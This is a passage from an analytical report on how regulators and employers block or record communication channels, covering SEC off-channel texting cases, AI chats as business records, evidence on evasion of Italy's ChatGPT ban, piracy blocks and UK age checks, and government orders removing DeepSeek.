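Searching personal phones is intrusive, arguably more so than decrypting office web traffic, because they also hold messages to family and doctors. Qatalyst dealt with this by requiring staff to have firm-issued phones from 2020. These phones kept messages to business contacts and separated out personal ones, which the firm either did not store or stored without reading. Staff could carry a second, private phone, but risked a fine or dismissal if they used it to message business contacts.

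### What the settlements required

Besides paying, JPMorgan had to admit the facts, accept a formal censure and hire a compliance consultant to review how it kept messages found on personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules. The 16 firms charged in September 2022 accepted similar terms, and ten of the 12 firms charged in September 2024 also agreed to hire consultants. The SEC asked firms to manage their staff and retrieve messages wherever staff had sent them, but it announced no requirement to block WhatsApp on office networks.

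The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) lists the steps the SEC praised in firms that had reported themselves by August 2024. These firms had given client-facing staff company phones, bought better surveillance tools, improved employees' certifications that they had followed the rules, run training, and started to archive off-channel messages. An approved texting tool probably matters most, because without one, a banker whose client insists on texting must break the rule or annoy the client.

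Attestations are weaker evidence, because an employee who has been texting clients in breach of policy has an obvious reason to sign one anyway. A false signature does make it easier to discipline the employee later.

### Firms that reported themselves

Qatalyst had done nearly everything on that list years earlier. It had told staff since at least 2008 not to use unapproved messaging, and from 2017 it supplied a texting tool that stored messages. It added Slack to its archive in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2022. Staff who received a business message on an unapproved app had to forward it promptly. Between 2012 and 2023, the firm censured and fined at least 17 people at all levels for breaches.

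After the SEC's first cases, Qatalyst collected data from a sample of its staff and found that several, including senior leaders, had still been texting about business. It told the SEC in March 2024. Six months later the SEC censured the firm and ordered it not to repeat the violation, but imposed no fine, citing its self-policing, its report and its cooperation. The SEC also found that Qatalyst had failed to supervise its staff because it had no adequate system for checking whether everyone was following the policy.

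Of the other firms in that group, Canaccord and Regions also reported themselves, and paid $1.25 million and $750,000. Stifel and Invesco did not, and paid $35 million each. The firms also differ in size and conduct, so self-reporting may not explain the whole gap. Two small firms that had not reported themselves, Alpaca and Focused Wealth Management, paid $400,000 and $325,000. The SEC said that Canaccord and Regions paid much less than they otherwise would have, but not how much less. In the August 2024 round, the three firms that reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million.

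These outcomes would have been hard to predict for a firm deciding whether to report itself. The day before the Qatalyst order, the SEC settled with Atom Investors, an adviser that had also reported itself. Atom paid nothing, did not have to hire a consultant and made no admissions. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the order for giving no reason for such lenient terms. Chapman and Cutler, another law firm, concluded from the Qatalyst case that off-channel messages could lead to enforcement action even when a robust compliance programme had found them.

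### Whether it pays a firm to look

A firm that is liable for missing records cannot defend itself by showing that its gateway logs are clean, so it has a reason to check what happens outside the gateway. It may also prefer not to know. Suppose a firm is almost certain that some of its staff text clients privately. It can spend C on checking a sample of phones, report what it finds and pay a reduced penalty R. Or it can do nothing, and pay the full penalty F if the regulator finds out, which has probability p. On cost alone, checking pays when

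C + R < p × F, or p > (C + R) / F.

If, to use invented figures, a check costs $1 million, the reduced penalty is $1 million and the full penalty is $35 million, checking pays when the chance of discovery is above about 6 per cent. If the full penalty is only $5 million, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. If the regulator gives no credit for self-reporting, the reduced penalty equals the full one and checking never pays, however likely discovery is. Heavy fines would then discourage firms from looking. The credit has to be large and fairly predictable, and the Atom order shows that the SEC did better on size than on predictability.

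The calculation leaves out other reasons to look, such as the chance that the missing messages might reveal a fraud that would cost the firm far more than a fine. It also leaves out the option of looking and keeping quiet, which is risky because a regulator may find out what the firm knew. According to the CFTC, JPMorgan had known all along.

A law that punished only the lack of a control would have given firms little reason to look for these messages. JPMorgan's policies already prohibited them, so a regulator who checked only for a rule would have found nothing wrong.

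### The SEC after January 2025

The SEC announced one more group of settlements in January 2025, worth $63.1 million, just before the change of administration. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* reports that enforcement has since slowed considerably. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) reports that Paul Atkins, the new chairman, said record-keeping cases had used up resources out of proportion to any harm to investors. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) said the campaign's 95 actions had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of resources.

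The industry had been making the same case. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter from the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, argued that the SEC had applied strict liability, meaning that a firm was liable for any missing record however hard it had tried to keep it. The letter added that the original rules did not cover conversations and that many texts now replace short phone calls. SIFMA wanted the SEC to exempt emojis and messages such as "I am running late". Asset managers made a similar request in ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), which called the penalties vastly disproportionate.

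Qatalyst's history supports the claim that no firm can capture every message. Its senior leaders kept texting despite sixteen years of warnings, fines and approved tools. But SIFMA overstates its case in saying that firms got no credit for good-faith efforts, because the SEC credited Qatalyst's efforts and did not fine it.

Gary Gensler, Atkins's predecessor, defended the campaign in October 2024. "Books and records are really important to control the risk in your firms," he said, adding that some people went off-channel for convenience and others did not (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting*, 2025). The SEC had also said in 2021 that JPMorgan's missing records hindered several investigations and that some evidence was lost for good. That weakens the point about investor harm, since nobody can tell what the lost messages would have shown. The industry can fairly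 reply that firms recovered many messages from phones, and that the charges they settled were only for failures of record-keeping and supervision. I find Gensler's argument stronger on why the duty should exist, but the industry's stronger on the size of the fines.

A Law360 article, *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, argues that the campaign improved firms' record-keeping. That is plausible, since many firms bought new tools, though bankers may not be using them.

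The rules remain in force. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, a fraud case that includes off-channel charges, a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss those charges and rejected the argument that the record-keeping rule was unconstitutionally vague. The judge also gave no weight to some commissioners' dislike of the rule, writing that "as of now, the rules say what they say" (Choe and Patrone, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The SEC scheduled proposals to amend both the broker-dealer and the adviser rule for October 2026, partly to clarify or remove the "business as such" test, and labelled both deregulatory (ThinkAdvisor, *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?*, 2026). Commissioner Hester Peirce, another critic of the fines, left in October, leaving only Atkins and Mark Uyeda, who share that view (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC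 Enforcement Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

Other regulators have not fully followed the SEC. In February 2025 the CFTC's enforcement division published a scale of penalty discounts, of up to 55 per cent, for firms that report themselves and cooperate. The SEC's settlements lacked that predictability. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight, still focuses on how firms supervise communications, as the title of Sullivan (2026), *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, suggests.

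SIFMA's most important request is a safe harbour. A firm with reasonable policies for keeping messages would not violate the rule, and its policies would not be presumed inadequate because a message was missing. This would make the duty similar to CIPA's, under which the FCC presumed that schools had acted in good faith. It would remove the unfairness in the Qatalyst case, but also most of Qatalyst's incentive to check its staff's phones. The SEC could preserve that incentive by giving the safe harbour only to firms that regularly check a sample of phones and report the results.

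### AI chats, meeting notes and agents

Rule 17a-4 does not mention AI, so it covers an exchange with a chatbot only if the exchange counts as a communication relating to the firm's business. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Under the SEC's test of content and audience, an email that a chatbot drafted and a banker sent to a client is plainly a record. An AI summary of a client meeting is probably a record if the banker sends it to the client, but is harder to classify if it is only saved. A prompt is even harder to classify because only software receives it.

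SIFMA has asked the SEC to settle this by exempting the inputs and outputs of any AI tool, along with AI-generated meeting summaries and transcripts. It argues that a prompt is not a communication between natural persons. This approach leaves a gap for AI agents, in which a model chooses actions and tools carry them out. SIFMA's draft covers messages between a firm's registered staff and its customers or other brokers, and some internal messages among those staff. An AI agent is not a registered person, so on a literal reading a firm might not have to keep a message that its agent wrote and sent to a customer. SIFMA says firms' duty to supervise communications would stay the same.

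An exemption for prompts would also discard useful evidence. A trader who asks a chatbot how to disguise a large order reveals as much as one who asks a colleague. A prompt has no client at the other end who might give investigators a copy, which is how the JPMorgan messages came out. The chatbot's provider may have a copy, but if the trader ran the model on their own machine, there may be no other copy.

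Regulators have so far approached AI mainly through supervision. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking what agents do, but it did not make either a new record-keeping rule. SEC examiners are asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026), at a time when the SEC's rule on protecting customer data has come fully into effect. Many firms would struggle to answer, since few have clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw's *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026).

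If the SEC applied the duty to AI chats, a firm could easily keep most of the records by having staff use an approved service that logs each prompt. But a banker could still use another chatbot on a personal phone, and the firm would then have no record of a chat it was required to keep.

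## Italy's ChatGPT block and how many people go around blocks

Employers who block a chatbot rarely find out how many of their staff still use it on their own phones, and few researchers have tried to count them. Blocks on whole populations produce better figures, because researchers can compare people who are blocked with people who are not. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI blocks users in China. British courts have ordered internet providers to block dozens of piracy sites, and Britain and some American states now require pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

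### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order limiting what OpenAI could do with the personal data of people in Italy. The authority held that OpenAI had no legal basis for its large-scale collection of personal data to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that followed its investigation, lists two other grounds for the order, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that it did not check users' ages, although OpenAI meant the service for those over 13.

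The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy. In *ChatGPT*, a notice from April 2023, Garante Privacy offered to suspend the order if the company met certain conditions by 30 April. These covered what OpenAI told people about their data, their rights over it and its legal basis for using it. ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

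The order applied to OpenAI, and Italian employers did not have to change anything at their gateways. OpenAI refused connections that appeared to come from Italy. The block covered only ChatGPT, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

### What Italian programmers did

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated the ban as a natural experiment. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, of whom 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. GitHub records the time of every public action, so they could compare activity on the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with activity on the first Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtract the change in Austria and France over the same days. Their main measure was whether a user had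 published a release, a version of a program that is ready for other people to install.

Among users who named a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day roughly halved, falling by 1.2 percentage points from an average of about 2.4 per cent. Users who named no organisation showed no change. Over the next three working days in the study, the shortfall in Italy was too small to distinguish from zero.

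But releases are rare, so the halving is based on very few events. Slightly under a thousand of the Italians named an organisation, and a drop of 1.2 points over two days means about 23 fewer releases in total. Broader measures of the same people's coding did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of evasion in Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. They used the pattern in other EU countries to estimate Italian search interest without the ban. On the first working day, actual interest was 52 points higher than this estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, and over the week it averaged 21 points higher. The scale measures interest relative to a country's other searches, so it can't be converted into a number of people. Use of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, barely changed on ordinary connections but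 rose by about 9 per cent on a less visible kind.

One study of Italy's ChatGPT ban concluded that developers lost two days finding a way around it and then returned to normal. The timing fits that explanation, but the study did not observe any developer getting around the ban. The recovery would look the same if people had switched to Copilot or gone back to working unaided.

A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They added Spain, enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Their main measures were whether a user had done any of several kinds of productive work that day, rather than releases. On these measures the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Among users with newer accounts, whom they treat as less experienced,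 the chance of recording any output rose by about 2 percentage points from 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down. The increase in accepted changes remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the increase in output was more doubtful.

The researchers have since replaced their finding that the ban halved output, so it can no longer be cited as proof that blocking AI cripples programmers. The later paper kept the same figures on VPN searches and Tor, and added that many firms forbid both tools on their devices and networks, so staff probably used them mainly on private machines at home. That might explain why only users with an organisation lost output in the first study, since their employers were more likely to control their computers. This is a guess,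 because the later paper's main results do not separate users with an organisation from those without one.

### ChatGPT's traces in Chinese papers

Four weeks is too short to show how much people will use ChatGPT once they have adjusted to a block. China is a better test. OpenAI has not supported ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and the Chinese government imposes its own restrictions. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT anyway by looking for its traces in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them.

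They trained a classifier on about 25,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, along with a copy of each that ChatGPT had polished. The classifier could learn to tell the two apart because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. It used four standard methods to estimate the probability that ChatGPT had worked on a text, and flagged any abstract for which the average estimate was above one half. They then tested it on abstracts it had not seen, and on 70 published papers whose authors had declared that they used AI to help with the writing. It did better than two commercial detectors, GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

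By August 2023 the classifier was flagging 12.6 per cent of preprints, including about 22 per cent of those from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. After allowing for subject and month, papers with no author in a country with access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be flagged on two biomedical servers, and 2.2 points more likely on a server for physics, mathematics and computing. The gap opened before the first major Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, was released to the public at the end of that month.

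The classifier wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. These errors were about equally common in both groups of countries, so they do not explain the later gap, but they do undermine the comparison for the first ten weeks after launch. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in that period and count this as evidence against the block, but the classifier was then flagging barely more biomedical papers than before the launch, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

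The study also looks only at abstracts. A scientist who struggles to write in English has more reason to have ChatGPT polish an abstract than an American who uses it to write code, and the study can detect only the polishing. To address this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in those without access. But demand may have been greater in China than in South Korea for other reasons. A flagged abstract also does not prove that the author got past the block, because an editor or translator abroad may have polished it.

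The study provides strong evidence that a great deal of use continued despite a country-level ban. Its evidence that the restrictions did not reduce use at all is weaker, since nobody knows what share of Chinese abstracts ChatGPT would have been used on without them. Scientists are also unusual, as the paper acknowledges. Their careers depend on publishing in English, and they may be better than most people at getting around restrictions.

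### One piracy site, nineteen and fifty-three

Both ChatGPT blocks left some alternatives open. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens as a block widens. It studies three court orders against six British internet providers that together served 98 per cent of the market. The first order covered one piracy site, the second 19 more, and the third another 53.

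The data came from a company that pays people to let software on their computers record the sites they visit. Each block applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the study compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light ones. A block that changes behaviour should change heavy users' behaviour most.

| Block | Visits to the blocked sites | What their users did next |
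|---|---|---|
| May 2012, The Pirate Bay only | Down 80–95% | Visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more; no more legal streaming |
| November 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | Less piracy in total; more legal streaming |
| November 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Less piracy in total; 7–12% more legal streaming |

Danaher and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort and risk of finding a replacement. Someone who loses a favourite piracy site usually knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to look for a new one, learn how it works and risk a virus, so a paid subscription may seem less trouble. A broad block may also persuade people that the authorities are serious, but they found more support for the first explanation.

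The paper's averages for the 2012 block suggest that even there most of the lost visits did not move to other sites. The heaviest users' visits to The Pirate Bay fell from about 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Most lighter users cut their visits to those other sites by between 10 and 28 per cent over the same months, so the heaviest group would probably have cut theirs too. Assuming that all their piracy would have fallen by a fifth without the block, roughly one lost visit in five moved to another torrent site. The true share is probably higher, because one visit can produce several downloads and the count may miss copies of the blocked site at new addresses. The count does include visits through a VPN, because the tracking software ran on the user's own computer.

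There are also reasons to be cautious about the results for the larger blocks. The researchers defined heavy users by what they did in the months before the block, and people who have been unusually active tend to do less afterwards even without a block. In 2014 the heaviest group had only 122 people. The study also followed users for only about three months after each block. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said that tracking companies' panels shrink quickly when researchers ask for longer periods. The same article mentions research on a German site and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites, both of which found that the effects of blocking wore off. An earlier version of the British paper, by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), disclosed that the American film industry's trade association, which favours blocking, makes gifts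 to their research centre but has no control over the work.

### Age checks and VPNs in Britain

Since 25 July 2025 Britain has required pornography sites to use effective age checks. Unlike an outright block, an age check lets adults keep using a site if they prove their age. They can also stop visiting, move to a site that breaks the rule, or appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the rule, gives figures on all four responses in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026).

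A sample of 32 services, not all of them pornography sites, completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by around a third over roughly the same period. Pornhub, the most visited, had 9.8 million British visitors in August 2025, down from 11.3 million a year earlier, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025).

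Part of the fall is probably due to people watching less pornography. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity, 47 per cent of adults said they had watched less since the checks came in. Other visitors moved to sites without checks. Ofcom found that ten of 17 sites that had never introduced checks had gained traffic, by between 8 and 365 per cent, with the biggest percentage gains at sites that started out very small. Ofcom concludes that checks work on the sites that use them properly but do not yet work across the industry. Since January 2026 the number of sites in the top 100 with checks has been falling, because sites without them are becoming more popular.

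American evidence is consistent with this. Ofcom cites a 2023 study of state age-check laws by Lang and colleagues, which found that searches fell for sites that obeyed the law and rose for sites that ignored it. Two newer studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Brown, Davis and Pope, found a similar shift in visits.

Ofcom now estimates that 2.2 million people in Britain use a VPN app on a given day, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025, and that use has stayed high. This estimate uses data from Similarweb and replaces an earlier series from Apptopia, which showed a peak of about 1.5 million followed by a decline. Newspaper stories about a brief spike are based on the earlier series. Neither series records why people used a VPN, and the extra million will include some who were worried about privacy in general. The new series also leaves out VPNs on computers.

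Children seem to go around the checks less often than the VPN totals might suggest. In a March 2026 survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5 per cent said they had done so to reach age-restricted material or features. In another survey, 16 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get past a strict age check, and 5 per cent said they had done it in the past year. Ofcom warns that children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher. Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8 per cent had opened a pornography site within a month, though 87 per cent of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Half of those children opened only sites with checks. The other half had found sites without them, which is easier than getting past a check.

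Adults' main reason for avoiding age checks is privacy. Ofcom surveyed people who planned to stop using pornography sites because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 76 per cent did not want to share personal information with such sites and 71 per cent did not trust the companies that carry out the checks. Among people who still used the sites and had ways to avoid the checks, 96 per cent had concerns about their data. One participant in another Ofcom study said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". The fear has some basis, since a 2025 breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had been using to review age appeals.

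### From a country to an office

An employer has powers that none of these governments used. It can stop staff from installing a VPN on a laptop it owns, and software on the laptop can record which services they use even when the network cannot. Such software let the British piracy researchers count visits through VPNs. Most of the evasion that these studies measured would therefore be much harder on a managed device. Staff could still use their own phones, but none of the studies measured that as a way around an employer.

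Employers can also punish staff who go around a block. Danaher and colleagues' review of earlier research suggests that action against individual users usually reduces piracy. A Swedish law that made it easier to sue file-sharers raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, until enforcement slackened and sales returned to normal. Dismissal is a more serious threat than an unlikely lawsuit, but it deters people only if they expect to be caught, and use on a phone is hard to detect. Senior leaders at the investment bank Qatalyst kept texting even though the bank had fined staff for years.

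The piracy results suggest that a firm should not block ChatGPT alone, as New York's schools did, because staff will move to the next chatbot they know. Blocking the whole category at the gateway would be more like the order against 53 sites, but those broad piracy blocks probably worked because a replacement was hard to find, whereas an employee can find another chatbot on her phone in seconds. The block can still make it harder to move work to the phone. A claims handler can easily type in a short question, but transferring a forty-page medical report takes effort and plainly breaks the rules. A gateway block may therefore be better at stopping the long, sensitive documents that worry a regulator than at reducing the number of questions staff ask, though none of these studies tested this.

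A legal alternative mattered in Britain too. Paid streaming services, which were easy to find by 2014, gained users when piracy became inconvenient. An approved chatbot could similarly attract staff who would otherwise get around a block. But in the age-check surveys, people gave up or avoided services that asked for their identity, which suggests that staff may be put off by a chatbot that logs every prompt under their name. Someone who wants help with a grievance against her manager, or who is embarrassed not to understand a spreadsheet, has a reason to use her phone even if the approved tool is better.

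Workers also differ in how strongly they are motivated to evade a ban. The scientists Bao and colleagues studied gained directly from better English, while many office workers gain little from finishing a report sooner. Others have targets to meet, and if a ban leaves those targets unchanged, they have much the same reason to evade it as the scientists had.

An employer could use the method of these studies to estimate its own displacement. It would block unapproved chatbots in some departments a few months before the others, and offer everyone the same approved tool throughout. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff in the first departments had been sending 1,000 prompts a day to unapproved chatbots. After the block, their use of the approved tool rises by 600 prompts a day more than in the departments still waiting. The other 400 prompts have either stopped or moved to phones, so displacement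 is at most about 40 per cent. This limit would be too low if some of the 600 were new uses that staff would never have taken to an unapproved chatbot. A confidential survey of both groups would help show how many of the 400 had moved.

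## Orders to remove DeepSeek from government systems

It is easier for a government to block one named service on its own networks than for an employer to keep client files out of chatbots in general. The gateway recognises the service by its domain, without decrypting anything, and nobody has to judge what staff typed. Several governments banned TikTok from their networks, and since January 2025 they have done the same with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek runs a chatbot on its own servers, but it also publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters), which anyone can download and run elsewhere under another name. The United States has tried to cover those uses too, with an order that extends to other companies' products.

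### TikTok on official phones and networks

Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022. It covered TikTok and any successor from its owner, ByteDance, and gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 60 days to write standards for removing it. OMB's guidance of February 2023 told agencies to delete the app within 30 days and to stop internet traffic from their equipment to TikTok. Deleting the app does not by itself prevent access, since a phone can still open TikTok in a browser.

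In June 2023 the officials who write federal purchasing rules extended the ban to contractors, with no exemption for small purchases or ordinary commercial products. The clause covers equipment that a contractor uses to perform a federal contract, including an employee's own phone, but only if she does contract work on it. It therefore applies to phones that no gateway covers, and contractors have few ways to check them.

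After Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas state agencies to ban TikTok in December 2022, public universities blocked it on their campus networks. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study social media, sued because the ban stopped professors from researching and teaching with TikTok. In December 2023 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, upheld the ban as applied to public university faculty. He treated the state's devices and networks as a nonpublic forum, meaning government property not opened to general debate. Restrictions on speech there need only be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. Pitman found the ban a reasonable way to protect state data from the Chinese government, and noted that professors could still use TikTok on their own devices and networks.

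People can get around a gateway ban by using their personal phones, but that option helped this ban survive in court. The Supreme Court's library filtering decision had likewise depended on adults being able to have the filter lifted. Pitman's reasoning would give much less support to a state that ordered private insurers to block a chatbot, because the state would not own the networks.

### The first DeepSeek bans

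DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in the United States in the last week of January 2025. Stan (2026) recalls in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* that the Pentagon's IT agency blocked it that month. Bloomberg reported at the time that defence staff had been connecting their work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the block. It also reported that thousands of defence personnel were using a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved platform that did not connect to those servers. The block stopped the data going to China but left the model in use, which was a sensible result for an agency worried only about its data.

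The Commerce Department and the Navy banned DeepSeek on work devices, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps. Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 covers state networks as well as state devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. A network rule also covers an employee's own phone on the office Wi-Fi, which a device rule does not, and the gateway can enforce it there by server name. DeepSeek's domain serves little else, so blocking it blocks much less unrelated content than a school filter does.

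On 4 February 2025, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Direction 001-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for Australian government bodies. It told departments and similar bodies to find and remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services from their systems and mobile devices, and to prevent staff from opening, using or installing them. Each body had to report to Home Affairs on its own work when it had finished. The direction does not bind government-owned corporations, such as the broadcaster ABC and Australia Post, or private companies, though some infrastructure operators have copied it.

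The Australian ban is based on how much data DeepSeek collects and on a foreign government's power to demand that data. Those reasons apply to the app and the website but not to a copy of the model on a server in Sydney, and it is arguable whether that copy counts as a DeepSeek "product".

Some American lawmakers wrote narrow bans. A Senate bill listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. Its wording closely follows the TikTok Act. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises a similar ban on the application for the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. Both texts target a service that a company offers, so an agency could still run DeepSeek's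 published model weights itself. An order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public in October 2026 rules that out.

### The 2018 law and the 2026 order

The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which a senior OMB official chairs. According to the council's rules in the Federal Register, its other members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government.

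The process begins when someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier to the council. The council reviews public and non-public information and can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies buying a product, or removal, which makes them take out what they already have. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Homeland Security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense secretary for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

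A supplier has limited recourse against an order. It can challenge the order in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, but that court has interpreted the Act broadly in the government's favour. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, it did so when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain. The government can therefore use the Act against domestic suppliers as well as foreign ones.

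In Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. The ban covers agencies' lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies also had to immediately remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on its technology, from their systems or seek an exception. DHS published notice of the order in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026 as document 2026-21447, with the full text in an appendix. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order in detail.

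The order exempts national security systems and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a category of highly classified intelligence, because other officials have authority over them. It does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A federal employee may therefore keep the app on a private phone, and any official document she pastes into it reaches China just as it would have from her work computer.

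An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must ask in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function or the national interest. It must also describe any other way of reducing the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, approves or refuses the request.

Mullin gave several reasons, some about DeepSeek's services and app and one about its models. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure. Accounts on the versions that DeepSeek hosts collect personal information and may track users, and prompts may transfer sensitive data to China. According to outside research that the order cites, DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws. Mullin also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but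 most of the order's evidence concerns the app and the servers.

The order includes gateway controls only as a temporary measure. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) quotes Mullin's order, which encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out, improve their logs, control data leaving their systems and flag anomalies until they had finished removing DeepSeek. OMB's TikTok guidance, by contrast, had required agencies to stop TikTok traffic. An agency could comply fully with Mullin's order by deleting every DeepSeek product and still leave the website reachable from its network, although many agencies had probably blocked it already.

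### Three months in which suppliers could not read it

The printed order lists 24 July 2026 as its original release date, and DHS filed the notice 87 days later, on 19 October (EconoTimes, *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*, 2026). CyberScoop dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, which would make the gap nearly four months.

Agencies had to act at once, but their suppliers did not have the text of the order. A company whose software contained a DeepSeek model could have lost a sale in August, or found its product missing from an approved list, without learning why. Only an agency can request an exception, but a supplier that knew about the order could have urged its customer to request one, or offered to replace the model. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice leaves unclear how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four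 weeks before DHS published the notice.

Under a standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, a contractor may not supply an item banned by such an order or use it in performing the contract, and it must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. The clause requires these checks at least once every three months. A contractor that checked in August could have found the DeepSeek order only if DHS had posted it there before announcing it.

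The first order under the Act, which removed Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' systems, also took effect before it was published. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) records that it took effect on 11 July 2025 and that the Director of National Intelligence's office published it on 18 September, 69 days later. Secrecy might be useful when an agency is removing software that could be spying on it, because an intruder with advance warning can hide. That argument is weak for DeepSeek, which agencies had been openly blocking for 18 months.

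Published orders make clear what is banned, but not how far the ban extends for contractors. The federal regulation on these orders, in the eCFR (the online edition of the government's rules), does not require private organisations to remove anything unless an order applies to prime contractors and subcontractors. FAR 52.204-30 prohibits "use", and lawyers at the National Law Review wrote after the Acronis order that contractors had to guess what that word covers and whether they must report past use that they discover. A consultancy that drafts a report for an agency with a DeepSeek model is probably using it to perform the contract, but one that uses the model only in its marketing department probably is not. If a consultancy uses one internal search tool for both kinds of work, the answer is less clear, and the safe course is to remove DeepSeek everywhere. The TikTok clause was clearer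 because it tied the ban to the equipment on which staff do contract work.

### One grant application and four ways to reach DeepSeek

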